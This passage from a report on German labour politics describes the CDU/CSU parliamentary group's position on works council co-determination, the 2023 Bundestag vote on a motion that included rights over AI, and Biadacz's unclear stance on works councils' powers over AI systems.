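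Jan Dieren of the SPD cited estimates that works councils represented about 39 percent of employees in Germany, down from about 48 percent in 2002. A stronger Works Constitution Act would change little for the majority of employees unless they first elected a works council.

### The CDU/CSU group's line

Biadacz's parliamentary group rejected Die Linke's motions, saying they went much too far. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2023), the group called co-determination a pillar of the social market economy and wanted problems solved where they arise, but held that co-determination ended at core business decisions.

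The CDU/CSU's vote against the motion with the AI clause on 8 November 2023 does not clearly show its view on AI, because the motion also called for a veto over business measures that endanger the environment and for binding rights over outsourcing and large investments. Every other group voted against it too, including the SPD and the Greens, who both said they wanted stronger co-determination. The CDU/CSU could have accepted a binding right over AI and still rejected the motion, although it gave no sign of wanting such a right.

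The CDU/CSU group's own ideas concerned procedure. Axel Knoerig, who asked the group's questions in the first two rounds of the hearing, referred to its motion on online works council elections, video meetings and an online notice board for unions. Bitkom's representative supported online elections and meetings. These changes would make works councils easier to run but would not change their powers over AI.

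The record of the hearing lists Biadacz as a member of the labour committee, but the committee's report gives the votes by group, so it does not show how he voted. Two years later, he told Zerr that the unions deserved credit for their victories, then asked for employers and unions to have more freedom to agree on hours. These remarks are consistent with his group's position, but equally consistent with the 2021 law. On working hours he stood closer to the employers than to the unions, but he has not said whether a works council should be able to stop an AI system or force an employer to train people for it.
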